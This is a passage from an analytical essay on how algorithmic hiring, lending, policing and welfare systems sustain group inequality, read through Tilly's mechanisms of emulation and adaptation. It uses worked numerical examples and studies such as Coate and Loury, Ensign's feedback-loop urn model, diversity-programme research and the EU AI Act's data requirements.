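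The same case shows why a shared correction may not be enough. The vendor applied its debiasing procedure to every model, but at 82 positions the models still had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The vendor's pooled audit did not reveal this, and guidance for New York's audit rule appears to allow the same kind of pooling. A shared correction works best when the fault is the same everywhere. If the fault depends on local applicants or a local cut-off, someone has to check each position.

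A vendor must also want to make the repair. It has good reason to correct a false label that makes its predictions worse, but less reason to correct a target its clients like, even if that target disadvantages one group.

### Whether copying creates inequality

If the first call centre's system treats A and B equally and the second firm has similar applicants, copying the system produces no gap. As Wright's reconstruction implies, emulation depends on some existing inequality.

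However, copying a system can create inequality that was absent in the first firm. Suppose the first call centre opens at seven and rejects anyone who cannot arrive by then. The rule excludes 10% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. The second call centre opens at nine but buys the first centre's whole system, including this rule. In its town the first bus from B's district arrives at half past seven, so the rule excludes 10% of able A applicants and 40% of able B applicants. With 250 able applicants in each group, the firm recommends 225 from A and 150 from B, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Cleaner training data would not remove this gap, because neither firm has a false record. The gap arises because the second firm copied a rule that suited a place with a different bus timetable.

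Copying can also turn gaps that cancel out across employers into a general one. Suppose five employers recommend 70% of group A and 50% of group B, while another five do the reverse. Across all ten, each group's average recommendation rate is 60%. If every employer then adopts the first system, the rates become 70% for A and 50% for B. With groups of equal size, the total number of recommendations does not change, so the gap remains despite Hedden and Raghavan's point about fixed jobs. In a field experiment, Kline and colleagues found that racial discrimination varied widely between employers, so replacing varied practices with uniform ones could matter outside this example.

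Each of those employers treated the groups unequally before any copying, but B applicants as a group were no worse off then, because they could do well at five of the ten firms. Correcting false labels once at the vendor would remove such a gap at all ten firms if those labels produced the first system's preference for A. If the preference came from the target or a rule such as the seven o'clock start, all ten firms would keep the gap even after the ideal data fix.

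## Adaptation and the routines that grow around a system

Adaptation, the last of Tilly's mechanisms, concerns the habits people form around an unequal arrangement. In Tilly's words, these can make the arrangement "habitual and sometimes even essential to exploiters and exploited alike". Adaptation depends on local knowledge, because people fit their existing practices and relationships into the unequal structure. A firm can replace a copied model in an afternoon, but applicants, recruiters and managers take longer to give up the habits they formed around it.

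Three groups adapt to an automated decision system: the people it scores, the staff who act on the scores, and the managers who retrain the model on the outcomes. Cleaning the training data does not change the habits these groups have formed.

### Applicants who expect to be turned down

Suppose the invented call centre has corrected its managers' old marks and then adopts new software, so that only people who have taken a course in it can do the job. People in group B have watched able friends get rejected for years, and nobody has told them that the firm changed its model. Of the 500 applicants from each group, 50% of A take the course but only 35% of B do. The firm recommends everyone who can do the job, 250 from A and 175 from B, and the impact ratio returns to 0.70.

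An engineer who checks the new records will find nothing to correct, because 325 of the B applicants really cannot do the job.

Whether the gap lasts depends on what happens to the B applicants who took the course. If they can show a certificate, the firm hires them, their friends hear about it, and more B applicants enrol the next year. Coate and Loury (1993) showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* how the gap could persist if employers cannot observe the skill directly.

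In their model, employers see each worker's group and an imperfect signal of skill, such as a test result. They set a standard for each group according to how common they believe the skill to be in it. Workers decide beforehand whether to acquire the skill, by comparing its cost with how much it would improve their chances of getting the better job:

share who acquire the skill = G(w × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)])

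Here *s* is the standard, F_u(s) is the chance that an unskilled worker falls short of it, and F_q(s) is the chance that a skilled worker does. The better job is worth *w* to a worker, and G(c) is the share of workers who could acquire the skill at a cost of *c* or less. An employer's belief about the share of workers who are skilled is self-confirming if it leads to a standard at which exactly that share acquire the skill. More than one belief can be self-confirming, even if both groups have the same costs and abilities.

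For example, the call centre could use a test that gives a pass, a fail or an unclear result. Of the able applicants, 35% pass and the rest get an unclear result. Of the others, half fail and half get an unclear result. The firm hires everyone who passes, but hires someone with an unclear result only if that person is at least 50% likely to be able. The job is worth $10,000 to an applicant. The cost of the course, including time, differs between applicants and is spread evenly from nothing to $10,000.

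| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the firm expects to be able | 50% | 35% |
| Chance that an unclear result comes from an able applicant | 57% | 41% |
| Does the firm accept unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a job with the course | 100% | 35% |
| Chance of a job without it | 50% | 0% |
| What the course is worth to an applicant | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Share who take it | 50% | 35% |

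The firm's beliefs about both groups are accurate, and so are the applicants' beliefs about the firm. If the firm had expected half of B to be able, half of B would have taken the course. The gap in hiring is also much wider than the gap in skill. The firm hires 375 A applicants and about 61 B applicants, an impact ratio of 0.16.

Coate and Loury's employers know each worker's group. The call centre's model is not given this information, but address could stand in for it, because accurate records would show that people from B's district with unclear results turn out well less often.

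Workers and employers would both be better off with the more optimistic belief, but no single employer can bring it about, because workers do not know which firm they will end up at and so prepare for the standard they expect from firms in general. An employer may also mistake the difference for a natural one, as the owner of Tilly's small manufacturer did in coming to believe that one group was suited to the job.

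If employers had to treat equal test results equally, both groups would have the same reason to acquire the skill, and the gap would close. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer based its decision on. That objection is weaker for an automated system that stores its inputs and scores, provided the regulator also checks for proxies such as address.

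However, equal treatment can close the gap by bringing the higher group down or the lower group up. Since the call centre's applicants are half A and half B, 42.5% of them are able, and 49% of unclear results come from able applicants. The firm would therefore reject all unclear results, and enrolment would settle at 35% in both groups. If A made up 60% of applicants, just over 50% of unclear results would come from able applicants, so the firm would accept them all and enrolment would settle at 50% in both groups.

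Coate and Loury instead studied a rule that outsiders can check more easily, which requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. The rule may dispel employers' negative belief about a group. But employers who keep the belief may lower the standard for that group so far that its members see little point in acquiring the skill. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment. They easily replicated most features of the good outcome, but their results diverged from the predicted bad outcome.

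A wage gap can persist between equally skilled candidates. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) describes a hiring market in which a firm offers one such candidate low wages because it believes other firms will too. The firm need not dislike the candidate. The result satisfies the usual computational definitions of fairness, including those that compare groups and those that compare similar individuals. Missing data cannot be the cause, since everyone in the model already knows the rules and the pay-offs.

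These models fit Tilly's mechanism only loosely. They give employers' beliefs a larger role than he did, and an applicant who skips a course has not built a routine worth keeping. They share his idea that people can sustain an arrangement that harms them by responding to it sensibly. They also suggest that adaptation does not always need an existing inequality. Coate and Loury's groups start out identical, so adaptation can start from different expectations alone. At the call centre, those expectations come from years of rejections that the firm has since corrected in its files.

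### Staff who act on the score

Staff can widen or narrow a gap by overriding a system. Suppose a system recommends 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 175 of 500 from group B, and recruiters add 30 people it rejected. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82 if all 30 come from B, and falls to 0.63 if they all come from A.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Alex Albright (2019) compared bail decisions before and after the law and found that racial disparities had grown. Judges in counties with more white residents changed their decisions more in response to the new default. Judges were also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar white one. More accurate training data would not have corrected this difference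 in overrides, because the two defendants already had similar scores.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2022) found that risk scores influenced Virginia judges' sentences for serious crimes, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk, because courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Staff may fit a new system around what they already do rather than come to depend on it.

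The clearest evidence that overrides can narrow a racial gap comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers use a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. They estimated that the disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the workers had always followed the score. The workers' actual decisions reduced it to 9%. The workers said they considered the whole case and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. However, a smaller disparity does not prove that they investigated the right families.

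Other evidence suggests that these workers could recognise some of the tool's mistakes. For a time, a technical fault made it display wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The direction of the overrides may help explain the different results. Kentucky judges who overrode the default made a lenient recommendation harsher, while Allegheny workers could also override a high score to spare a family an investigation. Interviews, time and knowledge of the case may matter too. Staff decisions also affect the next set of records. An investigation can find neglect that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and a defendant who stays in jail cannot show that they would have returned to court.

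### Retraining on what the system caused

Police records are a simple example of decisions affecting later data, because officers find more crime where they look for it. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. The police draw a ball, visit the district it represents and put the ball back. If they find an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes another visit to that district more likely. Adding a ball corresponds to retraining the prediction model on a new record.

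Suppose officers find an incident on 60% of visits to North and 30% of visits to South. If patrols were proportional to crime, North would get two thirds of them. The police discard all their old records and start with ten balls for each district. A typical run then looks like this:

| Visits so far | Balls for North and South | Share of visits to North | Chance that the next visit adds a North ball | Chance that it adds a South ball |
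|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 10 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| About 80 | 40 and 20 | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| About 530 | 250 and 50 | 83% | 50% | 5% |

At first the new records correctly show twice as much crime in North. By the second row the police visit North twice as often and find an incident twice as often per visit, so the records show four times as much crime there. By the third row they show ten times as much. In the long run nearly all patrols go to North, even though every recorded incident is real.

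Even two districts with the same crime rate can end up with unequal shares of the patrols. If each district starts with one ball, every eventual split is equally likely. If each starts with ten, there is still about a 37% chance that one district ends up with more than 60% of the patrols, only because of where the police happened to find the first few incidents.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that gives less weight to incidents in places the police already visit often. After finding an incident, the police draw a second ball and add a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from that of the district they visited. In the third row of the table, an incident in North then counts one time in six and an incident in South five times in six. The overall chances of adding a ball become 8.3% for North and 4.2% for South, which restores the correct ratio of two to one, and North's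 share moves towards two thirds.

Reports from residents reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose that between patrol visits residents report an incident 60% of the time in North and 30% of the time in South, and each report adds a ball. North's share of patrols then settles at about 73%, still above two thirds.

The urn is a simplification, since no real police force sends all its patrols wherever past incidents point. But it shows that the ideal data fix has to include adjusting for where officers have looked every time engineers retrain the model, because the distortion returns if they make the records representative only once. Even with this fix, North would still get more patrols than South, because its crime rate really is higher.

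Policing distorts the record of crime, but acting on a prediction can also change the outcome itself. Researchers call this performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a likely default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. A hospital that predicts a patient will soon have to return may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

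The usual notation writes D(θ) for the data that result when an organisation uses a model with internal numbers θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error in one case. A model is at a stable point if it has the lowest average error on the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data therefore produces the same model again.

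A stable model can be accurate and still sustain a gap between groups. Suppose 5% of borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, would default at the lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point of real risk for A borrowers. The same increase adds three quarters of a point for B borrowers because they have smaller savings. The lender starts with the same prediction for both groups, uses address to tell them apart, and retrains the model once a year on accurate repayment records.

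| Year | A predicted | A defaults | B predicted | B defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

By the end the predictions are exactly right, though only 5% of each group would default if the lender charged everyone the lowest rate. A lender that began by predicting 40% for B would also end up at 20%, so correcting the original data makes no difference in the long run. The call centre's course is different because it has two stable points, with 35% or 50% of B enrolling, so a correction could have a lasting effect there if it changed what both the firm and the applicants expected.

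There is less evidence on how such loops affect real groups. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly examined how well models predict and whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point. It adds that an error in one round affects the data for the next, so uncertainty spreads through the loop. Some of the gap that remains when a model appears stable may therefore be due to chance.

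Evaluations of live systems seldom follow groups through several rounds of retraining. Amsterdam's welfare pilot, for instance, lasted only a few months. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2023) used nearly ten years of data to study a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. Its predictions were accurate, but its effect on graduation was weak at most, and the researchers could not rule out that it had none. Predictions that hardly change what people do can create only weak feedback loops, so the strength of these loops has to be measured in each case.

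### Forecasting a gap before deployment

Most fairness tests examine a model's predictions before anyone uses them. Prospective fairness instead concerns how using the model will change a gap in real outcomes between groups. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary employment service that has training places for 40% of the unemployed. In their example, 60% of women and 20% of others have care obligations, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points. A training place lowers that risk by 20 points.

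The service trains one model to predict the risk and can use the scores in two ways. It can help the people at highest risk first, as the employment service in Flanders does when it decides whom to contact. Or it can concentrate on people at middling risk, as Austria's service proposed, arguing that training does little for those with very good or very bad prospects.

| Who gets the training places | Women unemployed long-term | Others unemployed long-term | Gap |
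|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, before the model | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| People at highest risk | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| People at middling risk | 58% | 41% | 17 points |

The records and the model are the same in both cases, so no test of the predictions could show which policy would widen the gap.

Zezulka and Genin forecast a result like this by combining three quantities for each kind of person: how common such people are in the group, how likely the new policy is to give them a place, and how people like them have fared with or without one. Under the policy of helping those at highest risk, for example, all women with care obligations (60% of women) get a place, and their average risk is 56%. The other 40% get no place and have a risk of 46%. The weighted average for women is 52%.

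In a later study, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) applied the method to Swiss records from 2003. They simulated policies for 32,148 unemployed people and compared ordinary risk scores with scores adjusted to narrow the equal opportunity gap between women and men. In the simulations shown here, people at highest risk choose first, and each gets the available programme likely to help them most.

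| | Women unemployed long-term | Men unemployed long-term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Equal-opportunity scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Women's actual risk was higher, and under the ordinary scores they received more of the effective training places. The adjustment made their scores more like men's, which underestimated their risk and left them with fewer places. This fairness correction would be sensible for deciding whom to reject, but it disadvantaged women because the service was using the scores to decide whom to help.

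The choice between the two policies mattered much less in the Swiss data than in the imaginary service. With ordinary scores and the existing number of places, favouring people at middling risk produced a gap of 3.4 points instead of 3.2 and left the overall rate of long-term unemployment the same. The programmes also varied widely in effectiveness. Vocational training and computer courses reduced the risk by about 11 points on average, while job search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it slightly.

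The method assumes away much of what Tilly meant by adaptation. One of its conditions, called "no feedback", is that the people who arrive after deployment have the same mix of characteristics as those who arrived before. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that this is not strictly true, since some people the service places in work will lose their jobs and return. They hope the effect is small because far more people are in work than out of it. For the call centre's course, the assumption would fail badly. A forecast made when half of each group could do the job would predict an impact ratio of 1, but the actual ratio would be 0.70. Forecasting the gap correctly would require predicting who would enrol.

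### When the gap does not return

A gap is less likely to return if the organisation measures outcomes independently of its decisions. The police could send one patrol in ten to a randomly chosen area and train the model only on what those patrols find. The records would then show twice as much crime in North as in South, wherever the other patrols went.

This works when a decision distorts the record, but not when it changes what people do. An independent test of the call centre's applicants would confirm that only 35% of group B had taken the course. To close the gap with group A, B applicants need the same reason to enrol as A applicants, and they need to know it. Suppose the firm announces that it will hire everyone with a certificate, keeps its word, and a third of the remaining gap in enrolment closes each year. B's enrolment would rise from 35% to 40%, then to about 43% and 46%, and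 the impact ratio would pass 0.9 in the third year.

The effects of a decision can matter as much as who gets a favourable one. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* models two groups of borrowers whose chances of repaying depend on their past loans. Repaying on time improves a borrower's future chances, repaying late reduces them, and being refused a loan leaves them unchanged. Under certain conditions, no single cut-off for both groups can narrow the gap between them without harming the better-off group.

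Suppose a payment on time adds 5 percentage points to a borrower's chance of repaying next time, and a late one takes away 10. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 1. An accurate lender that approves both therefore widens the gap between them from 20 points to 23. If it waived the late-payment penalty for the second borrower, that borrower would gain 3 points on average and the gap would narrow to 19. The lender could do this without changing its model, its cut-off or its training data.

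## Changing attitudes, data or procedures

A lender that waives a late-payment penalty changes its rules without changing anyone's opinion of the borrowers. Tilly expected such changes to reduce durable inequality much more than changes in attitudes would. If he was wrong, removing prejudiced marks from a file might accomplish more than his theory predicts.

### The dispute over beliefs

In a 2000 symposium on *Durable Inequality*, the sociologist Aldon Morris objected that Tilly underestimated the power of beliefs. Barbara Laslett, another sociologist, complained that Tilly belittled human agency. She read him as denying that the people who fill an organisation's categories can cause inequality, or that policies aimed at social change can do much to reduce it.

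Tilly still rejected the idea that bad attitudes cause inequality and that correcting them would remove it. But he conceded that distinctions such as gender carry their own accumulated understandings, and that beliefs matter where those understandings affect how people treat one another. He conceded nothing on agency, replying that people produce every effect in the book, but that inequality is often a by-product of something else they were trying to do. At the invented call centre, whoever chose to predict which applicants would stay a year wanted to save on recruitment, but the impact ratio still fell to 0.25.

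Tilly proposed two comparisons that could settle whether organisation or beliefs matter more. Researchers could compare similar organisational changes in places with very different beliefs about the groups concerned. If organisation matters more, the results should be much the same everywhere. They could also study places where beliefs changed a great deal but organisations hardly changed. Tilly would expect the inequality to persist there. He doubted that the evidence would support his critics.

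### Training managers or making someone responsible

The closest large body of evidence comes from American employers, who have tried both approaches. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined employers' workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had introduced any of seven kinds of diversity programme. They estimated how the make-up of management changed after each programme, comparing each workplace with its own past and allowing for national trends.

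The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If white women hold 20% of management posts, a 19% rise in the odds brings their share to about 23%. A dash means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
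| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The first three programmes make a person or group responsible for progress, and they had the broadest effects. Training, which tries to change what managers believe, had no measurable effect for two groups and was followed by a decline for the third. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had training, while fewer than 20% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

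Training did better among federal contractors, which had to write affirmative action plans and put somebody in charge of them. After training began, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for Black men in these firms. Among firms without federal contracts, the odds fell by 9% for white women and 11% for Black women. The effect of trying to change beliefs therefore varied with the organisation, much as Tilly would have expected.

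The gains were small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of management from 1.4% to 1.8%. The federal figures count everyone above first-line supervisor as a manager, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top. Because employers chose their own programmes, something else may explain the gains, such as a new chief executive who both set up a committee and promoted more women. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the make-up of management was already changing two or three years before a programme began, and by leaving out workplaces that never adopted the programme. Neither check altered the main results.

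A larger difficulty is that the study measured who became a manager but not attitudes. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) reports that hundreds of studies since the 1930s suggest that anti-bias training does not reduce bias. If so, we can infer little from its failure about what would happen if managers became less prejudiced. Tilly's second comparison requires beliefs to change, so training that doesn't change them can't provide it. Kalev and colleagues themselves warned against concluding that bias plays no part in inequality, since knowing the cause of a problem is different from knowing how to fix it.

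The effect of training may also depend on whether it is compulsory. An article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that five years after firms introduced voluntary training, the numbers of Black men, Hispanic men and Asian Americans in management had risen by 9% to 13%. Compulsory courses often met with anger. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

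### Procedures that backfired

Organisational change does not guarantee improvement either. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) extended the research to 816 workplaces and to ordinary personnel procedures, including job tests, performance ratings and grievance systems. Many lawyers and personnel experts had recommended these procedures to stop managers from discriminating.

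Of these, job tests most resemble an automated screen. In workplaces with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, introducing tests for management jobs lowered the odds for all seven groups studied (white women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian women and men) by 12% to 17%. In workplaces with a federal contract, most of the harm disappeared, with estimates ranging from a 4% decline to an 8% rise.

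Lower test scores in some groups do not seem to explain the declines, which were similar across the seven groups even though their average scores differ considerably. Dobbin and colleagues think that managers resented losing control over hiring and found ways around the tests. At the Swift meatpacking company in the 1950s, white managers told Black workers that they had failed tests nobody had marked, and promoted white workers without testing them. The researchers could not observe such resistance in their own data and inferred it from the pattern of results.

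Job postings, which announce vacancies, and job ladders, which specify who can apply for promotion, worked better overall. Without monitoring, however, job ladders were followed by lower odds for Hispanic women and Asian men. Having a diversity manager reversed both declines. The research group has since tested its results against newer data, and the *Getting to Diversity Appendix* (2022) describes an analysis of 806 workplaces that extends through 2015.

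These results support Tilly's claim that organisation matters, but they do not suggest that a new procedure will help simply because it is organisational. They also partly support Morris and Laslett. If managers defeated the tests because they resented them, or wanted to keep some people out, then the managers' beliefs and choices affected the outcome. Tilly could answer that monitoring reduced the effect without first changing the managers' minds.

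An automated screen closes some of the old loopholes. It scores everyone, and a recruiter can't falsely tell an applicant they failed without leaving a record of the true score. But a recruiter can still override the score or fill the post through a friend before advertising it. An employer that monitors only the model would miss both.

### How far cleaning data resembles training managers

Kalev, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*, thinks employers too readily assume that "the solution is just to reverse the cause". They blame prejudice for the problem, so they try to remove it. A data fix follows similar reasoning, because it removes traces of prejudice from the data and leaves the rest of the organisation unchanged.

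However, poor results from diversity training are weak evidence that data fixes will fail. A manager can resent or ignore a course, but a model trained on a corrected file will reflect the corrections. When the call centre changes the 75 wrong marks, the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 1, whatever anyone at the firm thinks of group B. One model also scores every applicant, so the firm doesn't have to persuade its recruiters one at a time.

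The resemblance is closer over a longer period. Suppose the call centre corrects its old file and hires 250 able workers from each group, but its managers still mark 30% of the able B workers as "poor". The new file will contain 250 good marks for A and 175 for B. If the firm retrains its model on these marks, the model will again learn to reject the kinds of B worker whom managers mark down, and the ratio will fall back to 0.70.

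The firm could prevent this by putting someone in charge of yearly retests for a sample of the workers marked "poor". This person would need the power to overrule the managers' marks. The data fix would then be part of a routine that someone is responsible for, and training also did better in firms where somebody was responsible for the results. Retesting would not help with a gap that comes from true records, because it would confirm them.

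### Inequality regimes

Recent reviews of AI in hiring use a different sociological frame, Joan Acker's concept of the inequality regime. In *Inequality Regimes* (2006), Acker argued that every organisation has such a regime, a set of loosely connected practices, processes, actions and meanings that maintain inequalities of class, gender and race within it. She asked what these inequalities are based on, how steep they are, which everyday processes produce them, how visible they are, how legitimate they seem, and what keeps people from challenging them.

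The questions about visibility and legitimacy apply well to automated decisions. Applicants at the call centre never see one another's scores, and a number from a model may look more neutral than a manager's opinion. Acker argued similarly in 1990 that apparently gender-neutral control systems can rest on assumptions that favour men. Dobbin and colleagues mention job descriptions that shut out parents who have taken leave by requiring years of uninterrupted service. A model that predicts uninterrupted service could also shut these parents out, even if its records were accurate.

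Acker's frame is also better at dealing with several categories at once. Tilly's theory works with pairs, and pairs can hide a gap. Suppose the call centre receives 250 applications from each of four groups:

| Applicants | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A men | 100 | 40% |
| A women | 150 | 60% |
| B men | 150 | 60% |
| B women | 100 | 40% |

The firm recommends half of each of groups A and B, and half of the men and half of the women. Both impact ratios are 1, but women in B are only two thirds as likely to be recommended as men in B. The diversity studies found this kind of division in practice. Networking groups were followed by gains for white women and losses for Black men.

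Tilly adds separate mechanisms whose steps one can follow. An investigator can use Acker's frame to identify referrals, a cut-off and a pay formula as parts of one regime, but cannot predict from it alone which of them would stop producing a gap if every label were true. Acker's frame also concentrates on inequality within particular organisations, so it explains less about how an arrangement spreads from one firm to another. An investigator might well start with Acker's questions to find out what is going on in a firm, then use Tilly's mechanisms to work out what a given remedy would change.

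### Correcting a vendor's scores

Many organisations buy a model that they can neither inspect nor retrain, so they can adjust only its scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students will not finish, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers used a research model but applied the limits that a vendor's contract would normally impose.

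The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups counted as disadvantaged. Small marginalised groups continued to get poor service.

McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", meaning that the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that students and advisers live with stay the same or get worse. They do not mean that anybody intends to deceive. An invented case shows how it can happen. Suppose a college has 100 students in each of two groups and 30 in each are struggling. The model knows more about group A, so the college lowers the bar for flagging B students and raises it for A until it flags equal numbers:

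| | A flagged | A struggling but missed | B flagged | B struggling but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| After | 30 | 7 | 30 | 18 |

The flag rates are now equal, but the college still misses 18 struggling students in B and 7 in A. It finds 35 of the 60 struggling students, the same as before. The model had little information about which B students needed help, so most of the extra flags went to students who were doing well.

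The adjustments also don't change the target, which is a student's chance of dropping out. That chance is a poor guide to whether an adviser's help would make a difference. In the Ontario data, international students consistently received the highest predictions of success. McConvey and colleagues describe an imaginary international student who struggles in his third language but isn't on any list, and whose adviser notices him only when he fails to register for the next term.

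The study covers one college and simulates the vendor's restrictions, so results elsewhere may differ. Still, it suggests that correcting a model's scores is a weak form of organisational change. The college changes whom it flags, but the vendor still decides what the model predicts and which features it uses. In Tilly's terms, emulation has brought in an arrangement that the college has no authority to alter.

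### Changing what a decision does to people

An organisation can instead leave the scores alone and change their consequences. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* compares three policies in its model of lending: a different cut-off, a milder late-payment penalty for everyone, and a milder penalty for the disadvantaged group only. In the model, a borrower who gets a loan and has a chance π of repaying on time can expect that chance to change by

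k × [π − c × (1 − π)]

where *k* is the gain from paying on time and *c* is the size of the late-payment penalty relative to that gain. The borrower benefits on average only if π is greater than c / (1 + c). If the penalty is twice the gain, the break-even point is a 67% chance of repaying. If they are equal, it is 50%.

The formula also explains why lending by itself tends to widen a gap. The higher a borrower's chance of repaying, the more that borrower gains from the loan. Varying the penalty in the earlier example, where the two borrowers start at 80% and 60% and gain 5 points for each payment on time, gives these results:

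| Late-payment penalty | First borrower afterwards | Second borrower afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for both | 82% | 59% | 23 points |
| 5 points for both | 83% | 61% | 22 points |
| None for either | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| None for the second only | 82% | 63% | 19 points |

A milder penalty for everyone helps both borrowers, but the gap between them still widens, only more slowly. In this example, the gap narrows only when the lender drops the penalty for the worse-off borrower.

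According to the paper, a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality may sometimes also prefer to help only the disadvantaged group. The example suggests one way this could happen. Waiving the penalty adds 4 points to the second borrower's chance of repaying and 2 to the first's, because the second pays late more often. If each waiver cost the same, the lender would get more for its money by helping the second.

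The paper tests its policies in simulations, some based on real mortgage data, and no lender has tried the policies. The example also assumes that waiving the penalty does not make people pay late more often. If it did, the lender would bear a cost that the table leaves out.

### An experiment with automated interviews

There is better evidence on automating the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions.

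Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to start and still be there after a month. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. Those it interviewed were about half as likely to report gender discrimination.

The firm got this result by changing who asked the questions, without having to change the recruiters' attitudes, so the experiment comes closer than the diversity studies to isolating a change in routine. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that better employers chose the new method. But applicants' perceptions may differ from how an employer treats them, and fewer reports of discrimination do not establish that the hiring gap between women and men narrowed.

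The AI conducted more of the conversation that recruiters otherwise handle in their own way, and its interviews drew out more job-relevant information. That could weaken opportunity hoarding, since an applicant gains nothing from sharing a hobby with an AI interviewer. It would not remove the advantage of having a friend on staff who makes the first months easier. Recruiters who read the AI's interviews also put more weight on standardised test scores. If the test predicts ability less well for group B, as the call centre's entry test might, a fairer interview could leave B applicants more dependent on a worse measure.

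Recruiters in the experiment also still made the decision themselves, whereas the job tests that backfired were meant to restrict managers' discretion. This may partly explain why the two reforms had such different results, though one study was a randomised trial of call centre hiring and the other followed management jobs over three decades.

### Which change weakens which mechanism

The remedies considered so far work against different mechanisms, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

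| Change | What it would weaken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One wage for one job | Exploitation | Invented arithmetic |
| Predicting illness instead of cost | A target that puts one group at a disadvantage | A large improvement in a real health-care model |
| Interviewing people with unfamiliar backgrounds | Opportunity hoarding | Estimates from one company's records |
| Giving every newcomer an experienced colleague | Opportunity hoarding | Invented arithmetic |
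| Checking each position separately | Emulation | Real gaps at pymetrics that pooled figures had hidden, but no test of a remedy |
| Milder penalties for the disadvantaged group | Feedback from decisions, part of adaptation | Simulation |
| The same interview for everyone | Interviewers' favouritism, which can support hoarding | A field experiment on perceived discrimination |
| Making somebody responsible for results | Possibly any of the four | Observation of 708 workplaces |

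Some of these changes can work against each other. If the call centre assigns experienced colleagues to help newcomers without paying them for the extra work, it may reduce opportunity hoarding but increase exploitation.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems include those used in hiring, managing workers, assessing credit, granting public benefits and some kinds of policing. Article 10 requires the training data for these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, "free of errors". It also requires providers, meaning the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to look for harmful biases in the data and take measures against them.

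This is very close to the ideal data fix of true labels and fairly represented groups. The article goes a little further by requiring providers to examine their design choices and their assumptions about what the data measure. Such an examination could have led someone to question whether a patient's costs measure illness. It would be less useful against an employer whose target measures exactly what the employer wants, such as the lowest wage a worker will accept.

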